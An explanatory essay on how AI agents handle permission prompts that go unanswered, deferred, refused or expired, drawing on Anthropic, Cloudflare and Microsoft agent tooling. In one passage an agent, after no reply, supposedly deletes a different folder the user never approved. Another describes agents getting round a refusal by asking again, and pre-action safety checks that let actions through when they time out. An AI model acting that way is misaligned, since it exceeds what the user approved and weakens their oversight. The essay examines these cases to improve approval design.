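Instagram gave its users the choice "Not now" but not "Never". Critics say leaving out "Never" is manipulative, because the company can treat a click from someone who meant to refuse as permission to ask again. A defender could reply that "Not now" commits the person to nothing, that people change their minds, and that someone who presses "Never" in irritation may lose a feature they would later have liked.

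These are good reasons to offer "Not now", but not to leave out "Never". The company can protect people from a hasty refusal by letting them reverse it in the settings, as browsers do. Whether leaving out "Never" does any harm also depends on whether the app asks again. An app that never asks again after "Not now" has treated refusers well, despite the label. If an app asks every week, refusers have no way to make it stop, and the objection seems right.

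### Recording why no answer came

A program can often check whether a message reached the person's device, and sometimes whether they opened it. If the check shows that the message never arrived, the program can send it again without asking the person twice.

Displaying a message doesn't prove that anyone saw it, as Chrome's quiet prompts show. A tap that opens the message is better evidence. But recording every opened message would reduce people's privacy and might make them feel obliged to answer. An assistant could partly avoid these problems by storing only whether the person had opened its own request.

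The system also needs different codes for different endings, as the false skips in Cursor demonstrated. A workable set might look like this:

| Code | What happened | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Not delivered | The connection dropped or the message failed | Send it again |
| Pending | The request arrived but has no answer yet | Wait, and do other work |
| Skipped | The person chose not to answer | Use judgement on minor, reversible choices |
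| Deferred | The person chose "not now" or a date | Ask once more, at that time if there is one |
| Refused | The person said no | Stop |
| Expired | The deadline passed without an answer | Don't act, and don't record a refusal |

Some tools for agents already partly distinguish refusal from deferral. AgentValet's *How pending approvals work for agents* lists four states: pending, approved, denied and expired. If approval doesn't arrive within about 50 seconds, the agent receives a message that the request is pending. It should then tell the user that the action is waiting for approval, not that it is done or has failed. In Qoder's kit for building agents, a request with no answer after 60 seconds fails with a timeout, and developers can raise the limit.

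The decision log in the sample code of Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* accepts only "approved" or "rejected", so it has no separate value for a request that nobody answered. The guide also suggests rejecting requests automatically after a deadline. A developer who did this would have to leave the timeout out of the log or record it as a rejection, even though nobody had rejected the request.

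### What agents do when time runs out

Software for agents follows very different timeout rules. Anthropic's developer kit lets a request stay pending indefinitely, but Anthropic recommends a "defer" decision if the user may take longer to answer than the program can keep running. The agent then ends its turn without carrying out the action, and the request stays in the saved session. The developer's application shows the question to the user and resumes the session once it has an answer.

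Anthropic sets no limit on how long a deferral lasts or how often the application can defer again, but by default the saved session is deleted after 30 days. If several of a developer's scripts disagree about an action, a refusal overrides a deferral and a deferral overrides an approval. Deferral works only in runs without a live user interface, and only when the agent has requested a single action in that turn.

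An earlier version seems to have allowed much less time for a response. jaan.to's *Handle approvals and user input*, a third-party copy of an older Anthropic page, gives the application 60 seconds, after which Claude assumes a denial and tries a different approach. By March 2026, Anthropic's own page no longer contained this rule.

Treating silence as denial prevents the requested action, but the agent may then attempt something else that the user hasn't approved. Suppose it asks to delete a folder to free disk space and gets no reply. If it treats the silence as an objection to deleting that folder, it may look for another folder to delete. It would have less reason to do so if it treated the request as unanswered.

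A sample program for Microsoft's Agent Framework asks the user to approve an action up to five times, waiting five seconds each time, before denying it. If the user explicitly says no, the program stops asking and denies any further requests until the user's next instruction. This stops the agent from getting around a refusal by asking again. A total of 25 seconds suits a live demonstration, but an ordinary user could miss all five requests while answering the door.

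Cloudflare's example waits seven days for someone to approve an expense, then reports that it is escalating the request to a manager. Another example sends a reminder after four hours and escalates after 24. Escalation is a good solution when someone else has the authority to decide, as with expenses. It wouldn't help with a personal calendar, because a manager's approval can't replace the owner's.

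Long waits can cause problems too, even if the agent can do other work in the meantime. A user who approves a new meeting time after three weeks may be approving a date that has passed. Before acting on a late yes, an agent should check whether the situation has changed, and ask again if it has.

Automated checks can also miss a deadline. Developers can have Claude Code run a script that checks each action before it happens. Anthropic warns that in most cases the action still goes ahead if the script fails or times out, so a broken safety check can let every action through. Developers can change this so that a failure blocks the action. Blocking is the better choice when the check guards against irreversible harm.

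### Asking too often

Requiring an answer to every request can let more harmful actions through, because people who receive too many requests may approve them without reading. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day and one of them is harmful. If it asks about all 100, the user might read only 40% of the requests properly, which gives a 40% chance of catching the harmful one. If it asks about only the ten riskiest actions, the user might read 95% of the requests properly. Even if the harmful action is among those ten only 90% of the time, the chance of catching it rises to about 86%.

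These percentages are invented, and the result depends on how well the agent can recognise risk. If the harmful action were on the list only 40% of the time, asking about everything would be slightly better. Harbach and colleagues also expect fewer unnecessary prompts to reduce accidental grants, though their study didn't measure this. Cloudflare advises developers to require confirmation only for actions with meaningful consequences, such as payments, emails and changes to data.

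Users can also reduce the number of requests. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* describes an option to approve an action and remember the choice, so that matching actions go ahead without another prompt. This works well for a narrow rule, such as permission to run one particular test. A broad rule can also cover cases the user never considered, and because the agent doesn't ask about them, it has no reply or lack of reply to interpret.
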